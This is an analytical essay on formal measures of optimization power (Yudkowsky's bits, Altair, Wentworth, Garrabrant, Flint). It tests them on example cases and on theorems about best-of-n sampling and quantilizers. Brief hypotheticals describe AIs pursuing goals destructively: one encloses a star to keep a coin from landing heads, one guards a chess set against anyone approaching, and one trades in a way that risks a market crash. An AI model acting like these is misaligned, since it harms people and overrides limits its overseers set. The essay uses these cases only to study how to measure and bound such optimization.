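Altair's 2012 measure divides the rate at which expected utility is changing by its absolute size:

OP = (dEU/dt) / |EU|

Altair wanted the sign to show whether expected utility was rising or falling, and a constant positive score to imply exponential growth, reasoning that optimizers naturally use their gains to make further gains. The measure uses an absolute value because a fall from −10 to −11 would otherwise count as positive.

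The formula passes the check for doubled utilities but not for added constants. An expected utility of 10 that is rising by 1 a year scores 0.1. If someone adds 90 to every utility, the same events score 0.01. Altair defended the formula by arguing that utility may have a true zero, since a system with no resources can't do anything. Altair also noted that nobody would assign a utility of 1,000,000 to stubbing a toe and 1,002,000 to getting a car. But a system's inability to act without resources doesn't determine what utility its preferences assign to having none. *What is optimization power, formally?* describes Altair's attempt as promising but inconclusive. One commenter on the 2012 post preferred to use the rate of change without the denominator. Added constants don't affect that version, but it doubles when the utilities double.

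A more influential proposal has the same problem with doubling. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth 2021) shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitable code. It assigns each outcome x the probability 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes. An optimal code for these probabilities uses log₂ Z − u(x) bits for outcome x, so better outcomes get shorter descriptions. The average length is log₂ Z − EU, so each extra unit of expected utility (EU) shortens the average description by exactly one bit.

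With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the description lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The baseline averages 2.31 bits, so an action that guarantees the middle outcome saves 0.67 bits. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 raises Z to 321 and changes the lengths to 8.33, 2.33 and 0.33 bits. The baseline now averages 3.66 bits, and the same action saves 1.33 bits. The measured optimization has doubled even though the preferences and events are the same.

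Wentworth acknowledged this freedom, noting that each utility function corresponds to many codes, one for every scale factor. But in the comments under his post, he also argued that compression gives a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small, which utility by itself does not. He was discussing a commenter's example of a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which someone likes three quarters equally and dislikes the rest equally. Singling out a liked state takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, and Wentworth took this small difference to show, correctly, that such a person is easy to satisfy. However, the figure comes from counting the liked states, as the 2008 measure does, and not from his code. Moving from a random state to a liked one shortens the code by a quarter of a bit on average if the utilities are 0 and 1, but by 2.5 bits if they are 0 and 10.

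As a measure of how much optimization has occurred, Wentworth's bits are expected utility with the sign reversed and a constant added, but the equivalence may still be useful for other purposes. The average description length is the entropy of the world plus its KL divergence from the distribution behind the code, so an agent that maximizes expected utility makes the world more predictable and more like a particular model. Wentworth hoped this would provide better foundations for a theory of agents, and the units may not matter for that purpose. MacDermott noted in the comments that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already been turning preferences into probabilities in the same way.

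### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant's suggestion, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel published and developed, was to give up convex-linearity. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility:

OP(p, q, u) = the minimum of KL(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with EU(p′) ≥ EU(q)

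An agent that greatly disturbs the world for a small gain gets credit only for the small disturbance that would have been enough to achieve it. For actions that lower expected utility, the measure subtracts the smallest disturbance that would restore an outcome as good as the baseline.

Suppose there are two outcomes and an action raises the probability of the better one from 0.5 to 0.9. No smaller increase would do as well, so the score is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. Raising the probability to 0.99 scores 2.33 bits, and raising it to 0.999 scores 3.98. Making the better outcome certain scores infinity, because the formula then divides by a probability of zero. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the sure middle outcome scores 0.14 bits and the gamble scores −0.02, so the two are again in the right order.

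The measure meets the other five formal conditions, with the same exception for complete indifference. Like any strictly monotonic measure, it ranks actions on a single task in the same order as expected utility. Unlike the measures in Proposition 1, it doesn't weight equal gains in expected utility equally. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds more than twice as many bits as going from 0.5 to 0.9, although it adds less than a quarter as much expected utility. Someone who thinks the last few percent are the hardest may well find this extra weight informative, and expected utility doesn't include it.

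An even mixture of doing nothing and the action that reaches 0.9 gives the better outcome a probability of 0.7. Averaging the two scores would give 0.37 bits, but the mixture scores only 0.13 bits, so the measure isn't convex-linear. It therefore gives no scores to single outcomes, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare to having entropy without a notion of information. An observer who has seen a system act only once can't score it without knowing how likely the other results were.

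The direction of the KL divergence affects which changes count most towards the score. Suppose an outcome is impossible under the baseline, and an agent gives it a 50% chance. In the paper's direction this scores 1 bit, while in the 2008 measure any such outcome scores infinity. The paper's formula gives most weight to preventing outcomes that would have happened, and much less to bringing about outcomes that would not have.

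If the direction is reversed to KL(p′‖p), certainty of the better of two equally likely outcomes scores 1 bit, as in the 2008 measure, but an even chance of the impossible outcome scores infinity. The rule in the railway example reaches each level of expected value with the least KL(p′‖p), so the KL column in that table is the reversed Garrabrant score on the agent's values. The authors note that other measures of disturbance are possible and don't argue for their choice of direction, so anyone who uses the measure should say which direction they mean.

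### Whether the conditions are right

A commenter under *Optimisation Measures* questions whether the score should follow expected utility. The commenter imagines a person who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so by strict monotonicity it must score higher, yet the robbery seems to take at least as much optimization. The reply accepts that measuring difficulty instead of desirability is very reasonable, but offers the opposite intuition that only useful optimization should get credit.

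The opposite complaint is at least as old. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the 2008 measure shows how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is "not one to fear". Both complaints seem right, because difficulty and benefit are different quantities and no single score can track both. Which one matters depends on what the measure is for. Someone worried about what a system could do to the world needs to measure difficulty, while someone choosing between two actions needs to measure benefit, which expected utility already does.

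Altair later rejected the utility-based approach. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair describes optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering over time, and says the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". On this view, agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but evolution and a ball rolling to the bottom of a crater both optimize without making such choices. Altair keeps the 2008 formula, so the measure still needs a baseline distribution as well as the ordering.

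This is a good answer to the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The 2008 measure never misranks certain outcomes, because the baseline probability of getting something at least as good can't be higher for a better outcome. Problems arise when someone averages its scores over a gamble, and Altair was working only with deterministic systems. The measure also passes the check that Wentworth's bits fail, because doubling the utilities doesn't change a ranking. Unlike expected utility, it includes how improbable the result was.

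However, the answer covers few of the systems that people want to measure. In most real environments an agent's actions are gambles, which a ranking alone can't compare. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* points out that even a deterministic system is hard to judge if it keeps running, because ranks can't be averaged over time. A judge has to pick one moment to look at, or use something like the best or worst state reached. Assigning numbers to the states solves both problems, but then the strongest optimizer is the agent that collects the most reward. Altair replies to the point about time that only the later state matters, since an agent that values its past can have memories of it in its present state.

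Dovetail accepts part of the criticism. *Order-theoretic optimization* defends using orderings to define optimization, because theorems that assume less apply to more systems. But it grants that an ordering shows only whether a system is moving up, and that comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically requires a probability measure or even a utility function.

### Adding up a sequence of steps

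One of Shannon's requirements was that the information in two independent events should be the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising next step was to find a similar condition for optimization. One candidate is that the scores for going from p₁ to p₂ and from p₂ to p₃ should add up to the score for going straight from p₁ to p₃.

Altair's draft already contained a measure with this property for orderings. "Relative optimization" is the 2008 score of the later state minus that of the earlier one. If a system climbs from 1 bit to 3 and then to 7, the steps score 2 and 4, and the whole climb scores 6. But any difference between two values of a quantity adds up like this, including a difference in expected utility, so having the property is little evidence that a measure is good. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* also describes systems that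 improve steadily, systems that get worse first as an investment, and systems that do little until a sudden takeoff. These all get the same total if they start and finish at the same levels, so Altair proposed plotting the score over time to tell them apart.

The condition makes the problem worse for measures based on utility. In the formula from Proposition 1, the first step uses the scale factor for p₁ and the second uses the one for p₂, while the direct route uses only the one for p₁. The totals match for every possible p₃ only if the two scale factors are equal. The scale factor therefore can't depend on the baseline, which rules out the version with standard deviations and most of the subtler possibilities that the authors had left open.

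Independent events also cause trouble for the 2008 measure. An example in Altair's draft ranks the results of three fair coin flips by the number of heads. The scores for the individual flips add up to the combined score only when all three land the same way. Three heads score 3 bits, as Shannon's rule would suggest. Two separate flips that came up heads would score 1 bit each, but two heads out of three score only 1 bit in total, because half of all results are at least that good.

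MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel did not plan to continue the work, and nobody seems to have found a version of Shannon's condition that leads to a better utility-based measure. They also suspected that imitating information theory might put form over substance, and that the search for a measure should start from a clear use for it.

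## Test one: does it clear up confusion about what optimizes?

To test whether a formula clears up confusion, a judge should write down some disputed cases, with the answers people already give, before calculating anything. Otherwise the judge can too easily pick whichever baseline gives the expected answer. The judge then applies the formula to each case and checks whether the result is definite, whether it stays the same under small changes that nobody thinks should matter, and whether people who used to disagree now accept it. Five cases are enough to compare Yudkowsky's 2008 measure with Flint's 2020 definition.

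The best-known counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps in water that the bottle would otherwise lose. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan recalls using it in 2018 against definitions that count a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be with the system absent or randomly scrambled. The cap meets that condition, but Filan sees it as a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay put.

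The second case is a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Dovetail accepts that the ball optimizes, but admits that most people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a rolling ball is neither. The third case is a coin that always lands heads. Yudkowsky thought nobody needs to describe such a coin as wanting to land heads.

The fourth is a program that plays provably correct checkers. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky said one critic's reasoning implied that checkers requires no optimization, since a program can now play it as mechanically as water runs downhill. He meant to show that the reasoning was absurd, but at least one reader thought he was stating his own view and objected. Yudkowsky then explained that he considers the program the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers from the normal starting position.

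The last case, from a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, has two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The commenter thinks pressing either is about equally hard, so a measure shouldn't give one press vastly more credit than the other.

### Flint's definition

Flint's definition applies to a whole physical system, including whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It also keeps moving toward them despite disturbances along the way. To apply the definition, someone lists the possible configurations, identifies the target set and the basin, and checks what happens after a disturbance.

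Flint's first example is a computer finding the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)². The program starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. With a step size of 0.05, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, on its way to 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.8 mid-run, the next steps are 1.35 and 1.40, and the program still reaches 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable like that. But the basin of guesses that lead to 1.414 is smaller than Flint suggests, because a guess of −1 leads to −1.414 and a guess of 5 makes the numbers grow without limit.

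A team building a house is an optimizing system too, because if someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

Flint describes three ways optimizing systems vary. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part it works on. A robot moving a vase divides neatly, but a growing tree doesn't. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot move the vase somewhere else, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different spot.

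Flint doesn't combine these into a score, so the definition is mainly a way to sort systems, whereas the 2008 measure produces a number. Flint acknowledges that the idea is close to an attractor in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change by fixed rules. One reviewer thought the clause about disturbances was redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will move toward the target anyway.

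### The cases under both proposals

The table gives two 2008 scores for each case, using different but defensible baselines. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Case | 2008 score on one baseline | 2008 score on another | Flint's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | 4 bits, if an open bottle would have a 1 in 16 chance of keeping its water | 0 bits, if the air is so damp that an open bottle would stay full | Does not optimize |
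| Ball in a valley | 10 bits, if the ball could be anywhere and the bottom is 1/1,024 of the area | 0 bits, against other balls released in the valley | Optimizes, weakly |
| Coin, after 20 heads | 20 bits, against a fair coin | 0 bits, against the coin's usual behaviour | Optimizes if weighted, but not if two-headed |
| Checkers program | The most the game allows, against random legal moves | 0 bits, if an equally good program would have played instead | Optimizes |
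| Two buttons | Far more for the best world than for the taco, if all possible worlds are equally likely | 1 bit for the best world and 0 for the taco, against a random press | Same answer for both |

The 2008 scores aren't stable. Moving the bottle to a damp room reduces the cap's score from 4 bits to 0 without changing the cap.

They also don't determine whether something is an optimizer. Yudkowsky decided that with a separate rule, that people should talk about goals only if no simpler description will do. The rule excludes the cap and the coin, and apparently also the ball, since anyone can predict how a ball will roll down a smooth valley. But Altair, who uses the same formula, counts a probe rolling into a crater as optimization in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*. Two people can therefore accept the formula and still disagree about the ball. The 2008 measure fails this test because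 Yudkowsky needed the rule to decide what optimizes, which the formula was supposed to do.

Filan granted that Yudkowsky's rule excludes the bottle cap but was uncomfortable with it, because some systems that should surely count as optimizers perform imperfectly in complicated ways that anyone could predict from their source code. A stronger counterexample was the human liver, which is hard to describe simply. Without a liver, a person would earn much less, yet it seems wrong to say the liver is optimizing that person's income.

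Flint responded that "is the liver an optimizer?" may have no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Filan, who had posed the problem, wasn't persuaded by Flint's definition and replied that a liver is clearly an optimizer, because it reliably performs various tasks in the body. Filan denied only that it optimizes income.

Flint's definition does better with the five cases. The ball is a weak optimizer because it can recover from a push but not from being reshaped into a cube. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. A weighted coin optimizes because it ends up heads whichever way someone places it, but a two-headed coin doesn't, because it has no other configuration to move away from. Someone watching only the tosses couldn't tell these coins apart, but it seems reasonable for the answer to depend on how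 the coin works. The checkers program copes with any move its opponent makes, though moving a piece by hand might create a position that the proof doesn't cover. A person heading for either button will set off again after a push, so the two presses count equally under the definition. That agrees with the commenter's intuition, but the definition doesn't reflect that one button matters enormously more than the other.

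These answers are less definite than they look, because a judge has to decide what belongs to the system. Flint says that a satellite isn't an optimizing system, since it doesn't return to its orbit after a nudge. One reader answered that air resistance slowly brings satellites down, so a satellite is optimizing for becoming burnt debris on the ground. If it carries a rocket that corrects its orbit, it is optimizing for the orbit, and the air resistance counts as a disturbance. Another reader pointed out that someone can add any number of dummy variables that reset to zero at every step. This can make the basin arbitrarily large without enlarging the target, so the system seems to be an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. Occam's razor would rule out the dummy variables, but people may still settle on different simple descriptions.

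The definition also requires a change over time. One critic described a program that differentiates a function symbolically and solves for its minimum in a single step. The program seems to optimize, but no estimate gradually moves toward the answer. The reply was that the computer running the program still passes through a series of physical states. That is true, but a definition that counts every such series as optimization would have trouble excluding an ordinary calculator.

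The bottle cap example has arguably been more useful than the result either proposal gives for it. According to one comment on Filan's example, it helped motivate the approach in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained models that themselves optimize. That paper, as quoted in Altair's draft introduction, defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The cap, the ball and the liver all do not meet that definition. This is progress, but people made it by arguing about an example, without using any measure of optimization.

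### Definitions made to fit their examples

Alignment researcher Adam Shimi describes how formal work can seem to clear up a confusion without doing so. Someone tired of vague arguments rushes to write down a formula and then studies its properties. This feels like progress because mathematics offers reliable ways to check a result, but nobody checks that the formula still fits the original idea. Shimi admitted to doing this with a measure of goal-directedness, a mistake that John Wentworth pointed out.

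The other trap Shimi describes is judging a formalization as mathematics. Mathematicians admire elegance and generality, but a formula made elegant by leaving out a crucial detail doesn't clarify the original concept. Shimi thinks most useful formalizations in alignment need only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions. Shimi gives the opposite advice to people from philosophy and the social sciences, who tend to formalize too little.

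Flint excludes the bottle cap from optimizing systems partly because a target set must be smaller than its basin, and the cap's target set, water inside the bottle, is the same as its basin. But the two are the same only because Flint chose to describe the basin that way. A colleague of one reader suggested including water molecules outside the bottle. The cap still fails, because molecules outside an ordinary cap don't tend to go back in, but a cap that let molecules in and never out would pass. The discussion therefore produced a better reason than Flint's for excluding the ordinary cap.

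Requiring the target to be smaller than the basin also excludes some systems that researchers would want to include. Another reader imagined a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and stops caring once anything disturbs that position. Its target is the same as its basin, as with the bottle cap, so the requirement excludes it even though it might fight off anyone who came near the board. For AI safety, misclassifying this AI would be a much worse mistake than misclassifying a bottle cap.

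To avoid the problem, Wentworth advises working through at least three uses that are as different as possible. The same advice applies to choosing test cases, since Flint's definition would have looked perfect if all five cases had been objects that roll downhill.

### Finding the agent in order to forget it

The 2008 measure needs a baseline without the optimizer, and getting one may require already knowing where the optimizer is. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city to explain the problem. Yudkowsky can predict the destination without being able to predict the turns.

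Suppose there are ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one route leads to the airport. A driver who turned at random would get there once in 59,049 trips, so the friend scores almost 16 bits for arriving. But Yudkowsky doesn't believe his friend turns at random. If he gives the friend a 95% chance of arriving and uses that as the baseline, the score is only 0.07 bits. To get the higher figure, he has to ignore the fact that his friend is an agent while keeping everything else he knows about the city. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", so the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

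The controlled experiment with the tidying robot doesn't solve this, because the experimenter has to know which object to take out of the room. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests looking for the optimizer after the optimization has happened, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A researcher takes a starting board whose final state ranks high in some ordering, changes a few cells, runs it again and checks whether the final state now ranks much lower. If it does, those cells probably belong to the optimizer. A few changes will mislead the researcher by creating a pattern that crashes into the optimizer, even though the altered cells were never part of it.

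This largely avoids Demski's problem, since the researcher needs only a probability distribution over boards and doesn't have to imagine the agent's absence. But it works only for fragile optimizers. A reader of Flint's essay noted that a well-built AI should survive the loss of a server, so a search for parts it can't do without might miss it. Altair accepts that some optimizers have no particular location and gives evolution as an example, since life would eventually regrow over any cleared square mile.

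Filan later found roughly the reverse of the bottle cap problem, in which a real optimizer makes no difference to the result. Filan adapted it from Frankfurt cases, thought experiments against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Suppose a second tidying robot waits in the cupboard and will start only if the first one fails. The first robot does all the work, but the room would have been tidy without it, so it scores 0 bits. A better estimate of the baseline wouldn't help, because the estimate is already correct.

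Altair also proposed "counterfactual optimization", which measures how far a system climbs an ordering, in bits, and subtracts the average climb from a set of starting states. Suppose water inside a bottle ranks at 4 bits, water outside ranks at 0, and every open bottle eventually loses its water. A capped bottle then climbs 0 bits and an open one falls 4. If half the starting states have caps, the average change is −2, so the capped bottle scores 2 bits. If they all have caps it scores 0, and if none do it scores 4. Altair thought measures like this would let people discuss bottle caps "much more precisely". They do, but the result depends on which starting states a researcher includes. A commenter under the toolbox draft thought it was the wrong tool. In the commenter's view, a cap isn't an optimizer because it isn't robust enough to keep the water in when its surroundings change. Dovetail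 still lists the bottle cap among its difficult cases.

### What the observer knows

Garrett Baker objected that the 2008 measure makes optimization depend on ignorance. Someone who writes an optimization algorithm knows where it will end up, so the result doesn't surprise them, and by that measure the algorithm seems to stop being an optimizer.

Altair replied in the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that the measure is a direct application of Bayes. The bits measure how surprising the result would be without an optimizer, and knowing about the optimizer doesn't change that, even though it removes the actual surprise. Baker still objected that nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that the bits measure optimization without defining it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object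 is. A third commenter thought the comparison failed because length is a property of the object, while the bits depend on somebody's probabilities.

Altair's reply deals with Baker's original example, because knowledge of the optimizer doesn't affect a baseline that leaves it out. But knowledge of the surroundings does affect it. In Altair's crater example, probes land on a planet hidden by fog and roll surprisingly far, always toward the same few places. They score many bits for someone who expects them to stay where they landed, and none for someone with a map of the craters. Altair accepts this in the draft introduction, explaining that the amount of optimization is relative to what people want to measure against. That seems right, but it means that two observers can both use the formula properly and still disagree.

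A related puzzle is that any system can seem to optimize for wherever it happens to end up. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, answers with the example of a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of giving this result, while the trick coin always gives it, so the odds become about 105 to 1 in favour of the trick coin. A coin could also be rigged to produce a particular random-looking string, but there are over a million possible strings of 20 flips. If one coin in 10,000 is rigged for some string, and every string is equally likely to be the chosen one, then after a random-looking result the odds that the coin was rigged to produce it are still 1 to 10,000.

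The argument is convincing, although it depends almost entirely on Bayes' theorem and the prior probabilities. To make the priors less arbitrary, Altair suggests giving more weight to results with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning those that a short computer program could produce. Altair also hopes to remove the observer by defining optimization as a fall in a state's Kolmogorov complexity, but hadn't finished the mathematics. One of Altair's examples of low complexity is an ice cube, which takes less information to describe than the same amount of liquid water. By that standard, a pond that freezes overnight has undergone optimization. Altair already counts rolling balls and might accept the pond too, but most people who wanted a definition of optimization hoped it would exclude processes like freezing.

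### Power, effort and wealth

The longest-running complaint about the 2008 measure is that it ignores how the optimizer got its result. Shane Legg, in the comments under *Optimization*, pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to hit if the whole space slopes toward it, while a larger target can be practically impossible to hit without such a slope. Phil Goetz gave the example of making a list of numbers as close to zero as possible, where lengthening the list raises the score without making the problem harder. Tim Tyler complained that the measure didn't count attempts, or how many of them had to be made in sequence, and suggested "factor" as a better word than "power".

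A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks. The first is to write ten million binary digits so that neighbouring digits always differ. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to write ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this task takes real ability and the first takes only a few lines of code.

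Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the reader has already thought of the short program. If people could only submit strings and be told whether they had succeeded, they would find the song sooner. He argued that the effort a problem seems to require, the optimization power exerted and the intelligence used are separate quantities. For example, Deep Blue exerted optimization power in every game, though its programmers made their effort only once.

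This defends the formula well, but it undermines one of Yudkowsky's claims for it. Legg noted that Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way to quantify the power of a mind. If it did that, a trivial algorithm with an enormous score would be a powerful mind, which it obviously isn't.

Tyler later agreed that the resource objection was largely ineffectual. Another commenter had pointed out that the measure counts only what a system achieves, so an AI scores nothing if someone smashes it after a year while its exhaustive search is still running. Tyler still maintained that people need to state the resource limits, because ten minutes and ten years of search give different scores. Tyler's concession is one of the few recorded cases of a critic accepting an answer about the measure.

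Yudkowsky's remedy, dividing by the resources used, separates some cases. Suppose one program finds a single item among about a million by using 20 tests that each halve the possibilities, and another finds it by roughly a million random guesses. Both score 20 bits, but the first gets one bit per step and the second about 0.00002. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* objects that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. The commenter reasons that resources are valuable because people could use them for something else, so it isn't wasteful to use everything on an ultimate goal.

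Wealth causes a similar problem, since rich people can also achieve improbable things. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and now has far more optimization power than Einstein. Conversely, a brilliant AI with no connection to the outside world has none. Yudkowsky answered that optimization power is the ability to shape the world, and intelligence is the efficient use of resources to do it. On this view, someone who loses their limbs becomes less powerful, but if they can still get their way, they must be very intelligent.

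That answer is consistent, and it makes the idiot's high score correct, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the score as a warning. Another commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then encloses a star to power its efforts to make sure the coin is gone. Its score can't be more than about one bit, because a fair coin would have met the goal half the time anyway.

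The clearest gain is the distinction between the power that a result shows and the effort spent on it. A later commenter reread the post and realized that they had been "thinking sloppily about power vs effort for years". In the commenter's account, people can observe power in a mind's effects without knowing how it searches, while effort depends on the particular method. This meets the test because the commenter became less confused and had no part in inventing the measure. Most of the clarification came from the arguments with Legg and others, but the formula helped by giving them a quantity that excluded effort.

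The formula deserves more direct credit for exposing an ambiguity in the term "optimization power". A commenter imagined a machine that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states and always reaches the best one, which scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, the combined score is 6 bits, although the machine hasn't become any stronger. A less reliable machine that reaches the second-best state twice and the best once scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, and nobody can tell from three attempts whether it was unlucky. The commenter proposed calling the bits from a particular run "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the average a machine would achieve over many runs. People had used one phrase for both, and adding up the bits made the difference obvious, so the 2008 measure partly passes this test.

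## Test two: do proved results depend on it?

A paper can mention an optimization measure in every theorem without needing it. To check whether a theorem needs the measure, a judge should first restate the theorem without mentioning the measure, for example as "an agent built this way can't do much more damage than the people it imitates". If nobody can do this, the theorem is only about the measure. The judge then substitutes the fallback wherever the measure appears in the proof. The fallback might be a different distance between probability distributions, ordinary expected utility, or just the phrase "optimizes hard".

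A counterexample is stronger evidence than a broken proof, because someone might still find another proof that works. A counterexample here is a case where the replacement quantity is small but the conclusion is false, and a few lines of arithmetic are often enough to construct one.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. The KL divergence of the picked answers' distribution from the model's original distribution has a well-known upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

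The derivation is short. Suppose no two answers ever get the same score, and give each answer a rank u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of this, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

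KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. With n = 1,024, the result is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits.

The divergence can be smaller if some answers tie or only a few answers are possible. With two equally likely answers, it can't exceed 1 bit however large n is. The formula still holds as an upper limit because several ranks now correspond to one answer, and merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ahmad Beirami and colleagues proved the limit for a finite set of answers with distinct scores, and that Youssef Mroueh then proved it without requiring distinct scores.

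Yudkowsky's 2008 measure gives a different figure for the same procedure. The reference model, used as the baseline, has probability 1 − u of doing at least as well as an answer of rank u, so the score in nats is −log(1 − u). For a single random answer, this score behaves like a waiting time with an average of 1. The best of n answers has the highest score, so its score corresponds to the time when the last of n such waits finishes. On average, the first wait to finish takes 1/n, the next takes a further 1/(n − 1), and so on, with the last taking a further 1. The expected score is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 1,024, this is 7.51 nats, or about 10.8 bits.

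Most of the gap of 2.3 bits exists before any selection happens. If n = 1, the procedure returns the reference model's answer, so the KL divergence is 0. But the average 2008 score is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, for the same reason that leaving the world alone earned a positive score in the example with three outcomes. The rest of the gap arises because KL divergence counts only how much likelier the procedure made an answer, while the 2008 measure counts the answer's full rarity. As n grows, the gap settles at about 2.28 bits. Either measure therefore works for comparing 1,000 samples with 2,000, since both rise by about 1 bit. But one can't replace the other in a theorem, where an error of 2.3 bits changes a probability by a factor of almost five.

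The best-of-n bound is a statement about KL divergence, so it can't pass the proof test by itself. People do care how much better the answers can get, and Aminian and colleagues derive a limit on that from the divergence. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the average reward can't rise by more than R × √(KL/2), with KL in nats. This limit is useless once it exceeds R, because no reward can rise by more than R. It already exceeds R at n = 20, and at n = 1,024 it is 1.72R.

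The proof still works if total variation distance replaces KL divergence, and it gives a tighter limit. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes, and the average reward can't rise by more than R times this distance. For the best of two answers, the limit is 0.25R, compared with 0.31R from KL divergence. For the best of 16, it is 0.78R, compared with 0.96R. KL divergence is convenient here because its formula is simple, but the result doesn't depend on it, so this is a partial pass at most.

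### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers offer a much better case for a measure. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces them with the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the action with the highest expected utility. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q shrinks it becomes more like a maximizer.

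Taylor proved that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of using the base distribution. This holds for any cost that is never negative, including costs the designers never thought of. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction q by 1/q and reduces every other action's probability to zero, except that an action straddling the cutoff gets something in between. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. If a human would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses the human's decisions as its base distribution will cause it at most once in 100,000.

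The proof uses the largest ratio between an action's new probability and its old one. This is easy to confuse with KL divergence, because for a quantilizer the KL divergence equals the logarithm of that ratio. Every action that remains has the same ratio, 1/q, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, equals the largest. With q = 0.1, both are about 3.3 bits.

Limiting an agent's KL divergence to the quantilizer's level gives nothing like the quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose the base distribution includes a disastrous action with a probability of one in a million and a cost of 1,000,000, and every other action has a cost of zero. The expected cost is 1, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can't raise it above 10. An agent that takes the disastrous action 20% of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution has about the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, 3.3 bits, but its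 expected cost is about 200,000.

Limiting the 2008 score doesn't limit expected harm either. An agent that always takes the single action at the 10% mark scores 3.3 bits, less than the quantilizer's average of 4.8. If that action is the disastrous one, the expected harm is a million times that of the base distribution.

Limiting the largest ratio is both necessary and sufficient for Taylor's guarantee. If one action has a cost of 1 and all the others have a cost of 0, the guarantee means that this action can't become more than 1/q times as likely. Since the designers don't know which action is costly, the guarantee has to hold for each one, which limits the largest ratio. Under that cap, an agent does best by raising the probability of the best actions to the cap, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. This strategy is a quantilizer, which is why MIRI can describe the design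 as optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this sense.

The largest ratio passes the proof test because the question it answers, how much worse than a human an agent could be, can be stated without any formula, and no weaker quantity would answer it. An agent that took strange actions for no reason would also have a high ratio, so one might object that the ratio isn't really an optimization measure, but the same is true of KL divergence. For a quantilizer, at least, the ratio rises from 1 without limit as the agent relies more on its utility function.

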